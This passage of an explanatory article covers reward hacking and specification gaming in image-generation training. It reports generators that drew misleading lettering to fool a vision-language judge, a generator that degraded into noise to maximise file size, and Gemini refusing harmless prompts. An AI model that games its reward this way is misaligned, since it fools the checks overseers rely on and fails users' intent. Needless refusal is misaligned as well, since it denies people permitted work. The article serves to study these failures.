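# Specification and proxy failures in image-generation systems

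## How image generators are trained on scores, and where intent is lost

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Ideogram, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train the network on a very large collection of captioned images, which teaches it what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. In the second stage, called post-training, they often train it on a score. The generator makes pictures, another program rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make pictures like the highly rated ones more likely. The generator before this scoring stage is called the base model.

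Training on scores has made generators much better at following prompts. When it fails, the score typically rises while the images get no closer to the user's intent, or move away from it. Intent is what the user wants the image to show and convey, including whatever the prompt leaves unsaid. No program can measure intent directly, so training uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a rating or a benchmark result. The failure arises where the proxy and the intent differ.

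### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers take a real picture and add random noise to it in many small steps until only noise remains. The network learns to reverse this process. Given a noisy picture, its caption and the step number, it estimates the slightly cleaner picture that came before. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used fifty steps per image. At each step the network predicts an average and the program adds a little random noise to it, so one prompt can produce many different pictures.

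Many newer generators are flow models, which do the same job by a straighter route. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe the usual recipe. For a picture x₀ and a sample of noise x₁, the training program forms blends

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

where t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The network learns the velocity x₁ − x₀, which is the direction of travel from picture to noise, and generation follows that direction backward. From a given starting noise and prompt, the usual sampler always arrives at the same picture. That is awkward for learning by trial and error, so Liu and colleagues put randomness back into each step during training, in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged.

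Neither procedure checks the finished picture against the prompt. The prompt guides each step through associations that the network learned from captions, which leave out a great deal. Black's blog post *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2023) explains the motive for training on a score as well. People usually want an image with particular properties rather than one that merely resembles existing images, and a score is a way to specify those properties.

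### The score and the training loop

A reward model is a program that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns one number. One way to build one is to collect people's choices between pairs of images and fit a model to them. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with about five million votes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers image A to image B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. An image therefore scores well if it is the kind that wins votes. Another way is to ask a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in words, questions about the image and convert its answers into a number. Some rewards, such as one for file size, need no learned model.

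The training loop repeats three steps. The generator makes a batch of pictures, 256 per round in the experiments of Black and colleagues. The reward model scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the typical score for the same prompt, and changes the generator's weights so that the denoising steps behind above-average pictures become more probable and the steps behind below-average pictures less so. In *Flow-GRPO* the comparison takes a simple form. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, and each image receives an advantage

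A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where R is its own reward. The next round begins with the altered generator. One model that came out of the 2023 work, *ddpo-alignment*, went through 200 rounds, or about 51,000 scored images. Ban and colleagues scored 1,152 images in every round when they trained FLUX.2, with 24 images for each of 48 prompts.

A picture affects the generator only through its score. If two pictures for the same prompt have equal scores, the update treats them alike, even if a person would judge them differently. The algorithm also has no information about why a score was high.

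### Six turtles

Black and colleagues call their version of this loop denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. In one experiment, they used it to try to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw the correct number of animals for prompts of the form "n animals", such as "six turtles".

They computed the reward in two steps. LLaVA, a vision-language model, received the image with a question and returned a short description. The paper's illustration uses the question "what is happening in this image?", and the paper gives no separate question for the counting runs. BERTScore, a program that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, then compared the description with the prompt. They used its recall score as the reward, which measures how much of the prompt's content appears in the description.

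As training went on, the generator began to draw lettering that loosely resembled the requested number. In the published example, the prompt asked for six turtles, and the image shows eight below the words "sixx ttutttas". The lettering was enough to shift LLaVA's description of the image toward the requested number. BERTScore compared only that description with the prompt, and no part of the reward counted the turtles, so the image scored well despite showing the wrong number.

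Black and colleagues call the result a typographic attack, in which written words override the depicted objects in a vision model's output. LLaVA's weakness at counting is a likely reason training settled on lettering, even though drawing the right number of turtles would also have earned the reward. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) found that vision-language models of that period counted reasonably well only up to two or three, partly because captions for more than five objects tend to say "a group of" or "many". If LLaVA's descriptions hardly differed between six turtles and eight, correcting the number would have barely raised the generator's reward, while legible lettering would have raised it every time. This explanation is an inference from combining the two papers, and the DDPO experiments did not test it.

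The same paper also describes a failure that did not come from a faulty judge. For the "incompressibility" task, the reward was the image's file size in kilobytes after it was saved as a JPEG at a fixed 512 by 512 pixels. The prompts were the names of common animals. The generator first added sharp edges, fine grain and sometimes extra animals. With more training, it lost all recognizable content and produced high-frequency noise. JPEG saves space where neighboring pixels are predictable. In noise they are not, so the files are very large.

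Black and colleagues chose file size as a convenient test because it is easy to compute and hard to request in words. The measurement was exact, but the prompt had no role in the score, so nothing in the reward required a picture of a dog to keep looking like a dog. The researchers had to apply that requirement themselves. For the paper's sample images, they looked through the saved versions of each model and picked by hand the last one before it deteriorated. They report that, with enough training, the images in all of the paper's tasks lost their meaningful content while the reward kept rising.

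### Specification gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Both cases follow a pattern that is older than image generation. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behavior that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down. They blame the way the task was specified, not the learning algorithm, which had done its job. The same is true of DDPO, since an algorithm that was worse at raising rewards might never have found the lettering.

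Reward hacking is the narrower term, for cases where something is optimizing a reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use it for what happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. To make this precise they compare policies, meaning complete ways of behaving (for an image generator, its whole habit of turning prompts into pictures). Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

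J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen is still left out. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, at least in a world with so few options. Among all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, they prove that a reversal always exists unless the proxy ranks every policy just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is conservative, since it shows that optimization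 could go wrong somewhere but not how often it does in practice.

The informal version of this idea is Goodhart's law, which researchers trace to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. Often the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward falls as the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call reward hacking overoptimization when it comes from pushing a reward too far in this way, and the incompressibility run is a clear example.

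### Where intent gets lost

The user's intent has to pass into the prompt, then into the reward, and then into the test developers use to judge success. It can be lost at any of these steps.

People leave things out of prompts because they take them for granted or because they don't mind either way. Ban and colleagues give the example of a request for a country road in an Impressionist style, where adding a woman or some flowers is a fair creative choice. Someone who asks for a minimalist image would probably object to the same additions, even though the prompt doesn't forbid them. The researchers had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, according to how much freedom the user seemed to be giving. When two of them labeled 400 prompts by hand, their labels matched the model's 77.8% of the time. Even a reward that perfectly measured whether an image matched the words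 of the prompt would leave it uncertain how literally the user meant them.

In the turtle example, intent was lost between the prompt and the reward, because the prompt was clear but the reward measured something else. Preference votes can also lose intent at this step, since a voter may choose the prettier picture and overlook a missing object. Ban and colleagues note that their vote-trained reward model does not explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt, even though the prompt is one of its inputs. Rewards can also miss obvious defects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one sound picture and one with visible flaws such as distorted objects. HPS, a widely used preference reward, scored the sound picture higher in 53% of pairs, little better than chance. The best existing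 reward they tried, ImageReward, did so in 68%.

Losses between reward and test are easier to overlook, because the results look like success. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colors and positions, and they reported the GenEval score as the outcome. They kept the training and test prompts separate but used the same kind of check for both the reward and the grade. The score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without a KL penalty, a training term that grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from the base model's. The equal GenEval scores hid a difference in image quality. On DeQA, a separate automatic measure of quality, the base model scored 4.07, the generator trained with the penalty 4.01, and the generator trained without it 2.77. Liu and colleagues caught this because they had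 included measures that were not part of the reward. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) likewise introduces a checklist score as a benchmark and then uses it as a training reward. There are good reasons to train on a careful measure, but doing so makes a high score on it weaker evidence of success.

Independent judges are also proxies, and they can disagree. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on their preference reward alone and had two vision-language models compare its images with the base model's. The trained model's win rate was 50.7%, about a tie, when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge, and 41.7%, a clear loss, when GPT-5.4 was.

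### Telling lost intent from inability

Some pictures are bad because the generator cannot draw what the prompt asks for, not because intent was lost. One prompt in the DDPO experiments was "a dolphin riding a bike", which the base model never got right. Black and colleagues point out that training on this prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, since no attempt would have earned a reward worth reinforcing. The model improved on it only because progress on other prompts carried over. This kind of failure calls for a more capable generator or better training data, and rewriting the reward would not help.

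Comparing a trained model with its base model is one way to distinguish an inability from harm done by training on scores. An inability is present before that training begins, whereas if the base model does better than the trained one, the training did the harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this comparison to define reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than the policy it started from. When Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram 4 on their preference reward, with an added reward for legible text, the resulting model won only 26.6% of comparisons against its base model. Gemini judged those comparisons, but the figure was 28.5% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and a gap that wide is hard to attribute to one judge's taste.

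The other sign is that the score rises while people judge the pictures to be getting worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generators this way. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a second scorer instead. Black and colleagues trained one generator on ImageReward and tracked it with a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the second score began to drop within 25,000 scored images. Such a drop is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence about whether the pictures showed four wolves.

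Neither sign is infallible. If the base model would also have drawn eight turtles, comparing the two pictures reveals only some stray lettering. A rising score without a better count is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the generator could have learned to count. Changing the reward can test this. Liu and colleagues rewarded counting with the formula 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, where N_gen is the number of objects that a detector finds and N_ref is the number in the prompt. Eight turtles in place of six would score 0.67 under this rule, and a written "six" would add nothing unless it changed the detector's count. With rewards of this kind, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 50% to 95% on GenEval's counting prompts. In a separate test, a generator that had been trained only on two to four objects went from 13% to 48% on prompts for five or six, so some real inability remained at higher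 numbers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is also newer and stronger than the model that drew the turtles, which may never have learned to count reliably under any reward. But a reward based on the count would at least have encouraged that model to correct the number of turtles rather than add lettering.

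## Working out what a prompt means before generating

A prompt usually contains far less information than the picture it describes. Someone who types "a bat in a box" has either an animal or a piece of sports equipment in mind, and probably has no opinion about the color of the box. A human illustrator would settle which bat was meant before starting, and would make up the color. The basic generators described above have no separate step for this. A text encoder, which is a neural network, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide every denoising step. If those numbers leave the meaning of "bat" open, no later step has to settle it.

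### Matching a phrase in every sense at once

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021), an early text-to-drawing program, is a useful first case because similarity to the prompt was almost its only goal. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network encodes text and the other encodes pictures, each as a list of 512 numbers, and the lists for a matching picture and phrase point in similar directions. The program starts with randomly placed colored curves on a white background, then repeatedly adjusts their position, thickness and color to increase CLIP's measure of similarity between the drawing and the phrase. This process changes only the drawing and doesn't train any network.

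As a safeguard, the program made several copies of the drawing before each measurement and cropped and tilted them at random, so that only shapes that survived these distortions would score well. Without the copies, the drawings got high scores but looked like nonsense to people.

Even with the safeguard, the program sometimes satisfied a prompt in more ways than the user probably wanted. For "Fast Food", it drew hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, along with two joggers in a footrace. For "a painting of a starry night sky", it drew a moon and stars in a painterly style, along with a painter and a canvas with swirls resembling Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. For "Yeti taking a selfie", it drew letters resembling "Yeti" in the top-right corner. Frans and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the behavior, so they don't show how often it happened.

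A little geometry shows why a similarity score encourages this. Suppose the encoding of "Fast Food" is the sum of two readings, **a** for hamburgers and **b** for running, and that these are perpendicular and of equal length. The score for a drawing with encoding **d** is the cosine of the angle between **d** and **a** + **b**:

cos(**d**, **a** + **b**) = (**d**·**a** + **d**·**b**) / (|**d**| |**a** + **b**|)

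A drawing of hamburgers alone has **d** = **a** and scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. Adding joggers in equal measure gives **d** = **a** + **b** and raises the score to 1. A person treats the two readings as alternatives, but the formula adds them together, with no penalty for showing both. Real CLIP encodings don't separate this neatly, but the finished drawing is consistent with this explanation, since the words CLIP placed closest to it included both "jogging" and "hamburger". The written "Yeti" probably helped too, as the lettering did in the turtle experiment, because CLIP also responds to text in pictures.

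### Words with two senses

Diffusion models don't generate images by maximizing a similarity score, but early ones also used CLIP to encode prompts, and some of them also drew both meanings of an ambiguous word. For *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) wrote 17 prompts containing ambiguous words and generated 12 images from each using DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. Both meanings appeared in 80.3% of the images. The prompt "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both an animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 images.

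Rassin and colleagues designed these prompts to provoke the effect. Most of the words produced only their most common sense when used alone. To bring out the second sense, they usually added context that favored it without ruling out the first, as in "a fan at a hot sports event". More specific prompts generally avoided the problem. For example, "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal.

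White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, proposed an explanation for why diffusion models sometimes depict both senses of an ambiguous word. A program translating "a bat" into French has to output one word or another, which commits it to one sense. A diffusion model only estimates what noise to remove at each step, so it never has to choose between the senses.

They tested the idea on Stable Diffusion. First, they averaged the encodings of two unrelated prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generated images from the average. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, although this figure covers only pairs that had already shown the effect. Averaging "cat" and "dog" gave a hybrid animal. They then used handwritten sentences, such as "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", to estimate which part of the encoding of "bat" carried each meaning. When they edited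 the encoding to favor one meaning, the images shifted toward it. This is good evidence that the encoding holds both meanings and that a diffusion model can draw both. The evidence about DALL-E 2 is less direct because they could not edit its encodings.

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) later did a broader count in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*. They gave eleven open models 171 ambiguous words as one-word prompts and generated 50 images for each. Crowd workers saw more than one sense in about 5% of the images. Rassin and colleagues also rarely saw doubling with a bare word, so this isn't a fall from 80%. Larger models were neither better nor worse. The models include Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, which are now old, so the rate may be different in the strongest generators of 2026.

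An image can also show only the wrong sense of a word. Many systems translate prompts into English before generating, which can make an unambiguous prompt ambiguous. The Russian word for a romantic meeting has no second meaning, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit. Kaskov and colleagues ran 37 such Russian terms through a translator and then through the generator Playground 2.5. On average, half of the images showed an unintended sense.

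### Comparisons drawn as objects

Figurative language causes a different error. In "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", no word is ambiguous, but the dragon only describes the island's shape and doesn't belong in the picture.

*Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested five generators on 193 similes, metaphors and idioms in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. GPT-5.5 graded each image from 0 to 3 on four questions, one of which was whether the image avoided turning the comparison into an object in the scene. Only 33.6% of images got full marks on that question, and 57.9% got a 0 or a 1. More than 70% got full marks on each of the other three, which covered the intended subject, the coherence of the scene and the figurative meaning. Idioms were consistently difficult. GPT-5.5's overall scores closely followed the average ratings of twelve people on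 a separate set of 30 images.

Newer models scored no better. GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, got full marks for keeping the comparison out of the scene in 33.2% of its images, and DALL-E 2, from 2022, in 32.3%. The grading may be too coarse to separate the two models, since they also scored nearly the same on scene coherence, where a large improvement would be expected. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models often draw the comparison than that they haven't improved at avoiding it.

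A second study, *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026), used a detector to count the objects. It covered 1,576 similes, built around 80 kinds of object that the detector could recognize, and five open models each generated an image for every simile. The comparison object appeared in 30% to 61% of images, depending on the model, and the detector's findings agreed well with people's ratings of 500 of the images. A more capable text encoder evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Qwen-Image, which encodes prompts with a large language model, had the highest rate, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which uses only CLIP, had the lowest.

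Common automatic scores are a poor guide here, and some are higher for images that make the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared people's ratings with CLIPScore, which measures the same kind of similarity that CLIPDraw maximized, and with PickScore, a preference reward. Both scores tended to be higher when the comparison object was clearly visible (correlations of 0.38 and 0.34), but neither had any real relationship with how well people thought the image conveyed the sentence. A generator trained on either score might therefore learn to draw the comparison object more often.

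A faithfulness checklist, a set of questions derived from the prompt, can fail in the same way. If it asks whether there is a dragon, a literal dragon counts as a success even if the prompt meant the word figuratively. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write five questions for each of 40 prompts without telling it which words were figurative. Of the 200 images they checked, 168 got a perfect score. GPT-Image-2 ranked first of the five models on the checklist but fourth on the measure that accounted for figurative meaning.

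### Negation

People also name things to exclude them, as in "a desk without a lamp". In two benchmarks from late 2026, generators often drew the excluded thing.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image without a cup failed, even for the negated prompt. Nine of the eleven open-model configurations did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. FLUX.2-dev, the best on positive statements, fell from 76.3% to 42.6%. The size of the drop varied greatly with what the statement described. Accuracy on color was 85.0% when the prompt asked for a color and 31.3% when it ruled one out, but accuracy on whether two objects were near each other or far apart barely changed.

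The 31.3% pass rate for color is worse than it looks, because most cups aren't red and a generator that ignored the words "non-red" would probably pass most of the time. The low rate suggests that naming a color makes it more likely to appear, even when the prompt rules it out. Elfatairy and colleagues did not run the prompts without the color, which would test this directly.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested commercial and open models in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They measured how strongly an item appeared when the prompt asked for it, then subtracted how strongly it appeared when the prompt excluded it. A perfect generator would score 1, and one unaffected by the negation would score 0. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image both scored about 0.09, and none of the three open models scored above 0.04.

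Those scores come from automatic detectors whose labels for individual cases agreed poorly with people's, so the exact values deserve little weight. A human check of images from two of the open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, is more informative. Annotators saw the excluded item or property in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it. There is no comparable human figure for the commercial models in the study, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-Image-1.5.

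The open models did slightly better when a prompt expressed a negative with an ordinary word, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", than when it used a phrase such as "no streetlights". An antonym names something a generator can draw, but many exclusions have no antonym.

Changing the text encoder helped even less. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation, its overall accuracy went from 14.5% to 14.9%. Many image programs have a separate box for a negative prompt, which steers generation away from whatever the user enters there. Frans and colleagues tried a version of this in CLIPDraw. Penalizing similarity to "Words and text" reduced the lettering in a drawing for "Hashtag", but many other negative prompts had no noticeable effect. A separate box also requires users to interpret their own requests, since they have to take the unwanted object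 out of the main prompt and enter it in the box.

### What the prompt leaves out

An image generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and nearby words can influence how it does so. When Rassin and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for "a fish and a gold ingot", the fish was golden in all 12 images. When they removed the word "gold", it never was. "A zebra and a street" produced a crosswalk in 10 of 12 images, while "a zebra and a gravel street" produced none. The fish's color and the road's markings, which the prompts didn't specify, both seem to have come from the other half of the prompt. A user might not notice, since a golden fish is plausible.

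The missing information may also be elsewhere in the conversation. Li, Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?*, told GPT-4o to add three to any number they mentioned. It acknowledged the rule in text and applied it correctly to the number 2. When they then asked for an image of two dolphins, it drew two instead of five. It also ignored an instruction to swap left and right. The paper gives only a handful of examples from one model that is now out of date, so it offers no failure rate. The examples show that a system can apply an instruction in its written replies but fail to apply it when it makes an image.

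*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, says that the team trained its Krea 2 image models mostly on long captions full of visual detail, while users tend to type short, conversational prompts. Few users write longer prompts, the obvious remedy, so someone or something else has to supply the missing detail.

### Asking the user, or offering a choice

The most direct way to find out what a user means is to ask. Kaskov and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Mehrabi and colleagues in which a language model looks for ambiguities in a prompt, then either asks a clarifying question or generates several candidate images. Hahn and colleagues developed the question-asking approach in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024). Their system keeps an editable record of what the user seems to want, with a confidence level for each item, and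 asks about the items with low confidence. To test it, they had a second program simulate a user who wanted a particular picture. Images generated after the questions were closer to that picture than images generated from the opening prompt alone.

A simulated user with a finished picture in mind is easier to question than a real user, because it can answer every question and will keep answering. Real users often haven't decided what they want, and each question delays the image. A question is worth the delay when the possible answers lead to very different pictures and a guess could easily be wrong. For example, it is worth asking which kind of bat the user means, but usually not what color a box should be.

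Showing several images avoids the questions and lets people recognize what they want. It takes more computation, though, and the user has to look through the results. It also works only if the images differ in the relevant way. Some of White and Cotterell's prompts produced one sense in some images and the other sense in others, so a small set would probably give the user a choice between them. Several images are less likely to help with negation, because if one picture of a desk has an unwanted lamp, the next three probably will too. Gautam and colleagues redrew the images for 1,000 pairs of prompts four times each, and their automatic label for the result stayed the same 93% to 94% of the time.

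Software can also do the choosing. Wang and colleagues regenerated an image up to five times and kept the first one in which their detector found no comparison object, which reduced the problem in some models. Part of the measured improvement is automatic, because the same detector picked the images and evaluated the results.

### Rewriting the prompt

The third option is to have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. This takes no effort from the user, but the rewriter may make choices that should have been the user's, and the user may never see the new text.

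Rewriting works best when the original request already contains the answer. In the translation experiment, Kaskov and colleagues had a language model expand the Russian prompt before translating it. The share of images showing the wrong sense fell from 50% to 22%, because the expansion carried the Russian meaning into the English text. Ma and colleagues had a language model identify the subject and the comparison in each figurative prompt. The model then added guidance to show the subject and express the comparison's qualities through things like color and light, without depicting the comparison as an object. The average grade for keeping the comparison out of the scene rose by 1.08 points on the three-point scale. A general warning against adding unsupported content, used as a control, barely changed that grade.

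A prompt that says only "bat", however, gives the rewriter no context for choosing a sense. Kaskov and colleagues also expanded their one-word English prompts for the generator PixArt-α. The share of images showing two senses fell only from 5.54% to 5.03% by the crowd workers' count, but from 9.58% to 5.66% by an automatic judge's. Neither count measures whether the remaining sense was the intended one, which can't be determined from a one-word prompt.

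Lee and colleagues built the prompt expander for Krea 2 by training an open-source language model to rewrite short prompts as long image captions. To create the training pairs, they collected long captions and had a second language model turn each one into a prompt like those users type, which was shorter and more conversational and left out many of the visual details. They also generated examples of intermediate reasoning, in which the expander works out what the user wants before it writes the caption, and they report that this step improved the results.

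In this first stage, every synthetic short prompt comes from one caption, so each omitted detail has a single correct value during training. A real user who omits a detail may have no value in mind, or may expect a different one. An expander could learn to write plausible captions without learning which details the user cares about.

Lee and colleagues added their second stage for a related reason, which is that an expander can imitate captions well without improving the final image. They trained the expander with reinforcement learning, using the same kind of trial and error described earlier for image generators. The expander writes a longer prompt, the image model draws it, and the image receives a score for quality and likely preference. Separate checks on the text test whether the expansion is still faithful to the original request. Further checks look for unacceptable content or content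 that the user clearly didn't ask for. Because violations are rare, these checks act as gates on the whole reward instead of adding another score to the total.

The training prompts were chosen to include known failures. Some were real user prompts, and others came from bug reports, images that people inside the company had disliked, and handwritten examples with many generated variants. The selection favored prompts that were "hard but not hopeless", on which some attempts would score well and others badly, because in this kind of training the model learns only from differences in score.

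The expander also tended to settle into a single safe style that scored well. To counter this, Lee and colleagues rewarded it when the images from a group of expansions differed from one another, as measured by DINOv3, a network that encodes images. They tried gradually reducing this reward during training, but the images quickly grew more alike once its weight became too small, so they had to keep it on throughout.

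This is overoptimization at the stage of interpreting the prompt. The image scores alone rewarded the expander for turning many different requests into the same kind of attractive picture. The diversity reward is also a proxy, since it measures whether images look different, not whether any of them matches what the user had in mind. The system therefore relies on the faithfulness checks to keep variety within what the request allows. Lee and colleagues don't report how often those checks catch an unfaithful expansion, or how the expander compares with a simpler one, so their report is better evidence of how to build such a system than of how well it works.

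### When variety overrides the context

Google's Gemini app showed in February 2024 what can happen when a system varies something the request had already settled. Users who asked for historical figures, including German soldiers of the Second World War, received pictures of people of various races in roles where that was plainly wrong. Google suspended the generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, explained the failure in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.*

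According to Raghavan, Google tuned Gemini's image feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range. The aim was reasonable, but the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a particular kind of person or a historical setting. A second fault made the app too cautious, so it refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan does not explain how the tuning worked or say whether the app added words to users' prompts, as many people assumed at the time.

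In the dog-walking example, the prompt leaves the person's appearance open. Without any tuning, the default would come from the training images, which have their own biases. A prompt for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention race either, but the date and the uniform largely determine it. A rule that checks only for an explicit description would treat the two prompts alike. The rewriter has to estimate how much the context implies, and one way to make that estimate explicit is to label each prompt by how much freedom it allows, as Ban and colleagues did. Developers can test for this failure by pairing prompts that leave a detail open with similar prompts whose context settles it, then checking that the detail varies only in images from the first kind.

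## Choosing a reward and finding out what it measures

Training requires a score for each picture. Developers usually get it from an existing scorer, and most scorers were trained on a task that only resembles judging whether a picture is what someone wanted. Knowing what a scorer was trained on helps predict which bad pictures will get high scores. Developers can check that prediction on a few hundred test images before paying for a training run.

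### Similarity between picture and prompt

When CLIP is used as a reward, the score is the cosine similarity between its encodings of an image and a text. CLIP was trained to raise this score for matching images and captions and lower it for mismatched ones. Recognizing the objects in a photo is usually enough to tell its caption from those of other photos, and the arrangement of the objects seldom matters.

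Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, measured what this kind of training leaves out. They scored each image against a correct and an incorrect description, so guessing would be right half the time. CLIP scored the correct description higher 89.9% of the time when the incorrect one had an extra object or property inserted, but 48.9% of the time when the descriptions differed in where an object was.

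CLIP also confuses things with their written names. In a well-known demonstration, a paper label reading "iPad" on an apple shifted a network's answer from the fruit toward the device. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suggest that the confusion comes from training images in which a word often appears next to the thing it names, as on packaging and signs. A written word and an object that often appear with the same captions would then get similar encodings.

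To test for this similarity, they used only CLIP's image encoder to match ordinary photographs with pictures of plain words. The correct word ranked first for 15.6% of photos in a collection of scenes and 10.6% in a collection of objects, where chance was well below 1%. They also collected 180 images of objects with misleading labels, and CLIP identified the object correctly in only 49.4% of them.

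Materzyńska and colleagues then trained a filter that discards the part of the encoding used for spelling. Accuracy on the mislabeled objects rose to 77.2%. When they generated images to maximize similarity using only the rest of the encoding, legible target words almost disappeared. This is good evidence that CLIP's ability to read causes lettering like the "Yeti" in CLIPDraw's picture. Two popular rewards, PickScore and HPSv2, are retrained versions of CLIP and may have inherited the weakness, but these experiments tested only CLIP.

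### Scores that ignore the prompt

An aesthetic predictor takes only an image as input, not the prompt. The common version is a small network, trained on pictures that people had rated, that converts CLIP's encoding of an image into a rating. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the result as a prompt-independent measure of visual aesthetics. An attractive photograph of a horse therefore scores the same whether the user asked for a horse or for six turtles. Style also affects the score, and according to the supplement to *HPSv3* (2025), a widely used open predictor strongly favors oil paintings.

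Even so, an aesthetic predictor can forecast people's choices better than CLIP. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers on four sets of image pairs in which people had chosen between two images for the same prompt. On the newest set, the aesthetic predictor picked the winner 59.9% of the time and CLIP 48.6%. CLIP was ahead on only one of the four sets. Much of what decides a vote can apparently be seen without knowing the prompt, so any reward trained on votes may favor images for qualities unrelated to what the user asked for.

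### Rewards learned from people's choices

Preference rewards score an image together with its prompt, and three of the best known, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, date from 2023. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rate and rank images for 8,878 prompts from real users, which produced 136,892 pairs. They used most of these pairs to train BLIP, another network that handles images and text together. PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices by people using image generators, and HPSv2 from about 798,000 choices by annotators. HPSv3, from 2025, is built on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B and learned from about 1.5 million pairs.

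All four learn from pairs in essentially the same way, with the Bradley–Terry formula introduced earlier:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with four images of an ocean with clouds and birds, which score 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. The formula gives the first image a 57% chance of ranking above the second and a 93% chance of ranking above the last. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged.

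Training adjusts the model to make the winning images more probable. The penalty for each vote is −ln P, where P is the probability the model had assigned to the image that won. A vote for the first ocean picture over the second has a penalty of 0.55 and changes the model moderately, while a vote for the last picture over the first has a penalty of 2.67 and changes it much more.

People often disagree about which of two images is better, which limits how accurate a preference reward can appear. In the ImageReward data, two annotators picked the same image 65.3% of the time on average. The finished reward matched the annotators' choices 65.1% of the time on test prompts, about as often as another annotator would have.

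### Beauty and fidelity in one number

A vote records which image won but not why, and so does the score that a model learns from it. Su and colleagues make this precise by splitting the score into two parts. The first, b, is the image's average score across all prompts, so it reflects whatever the image earns regardless of the request. The second, m, is the remainder, which depends on how the image fits this particular prompt. For two images with the same prompt,

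r_A − r_B = (b_A − b_B) + (m_A − m_B)

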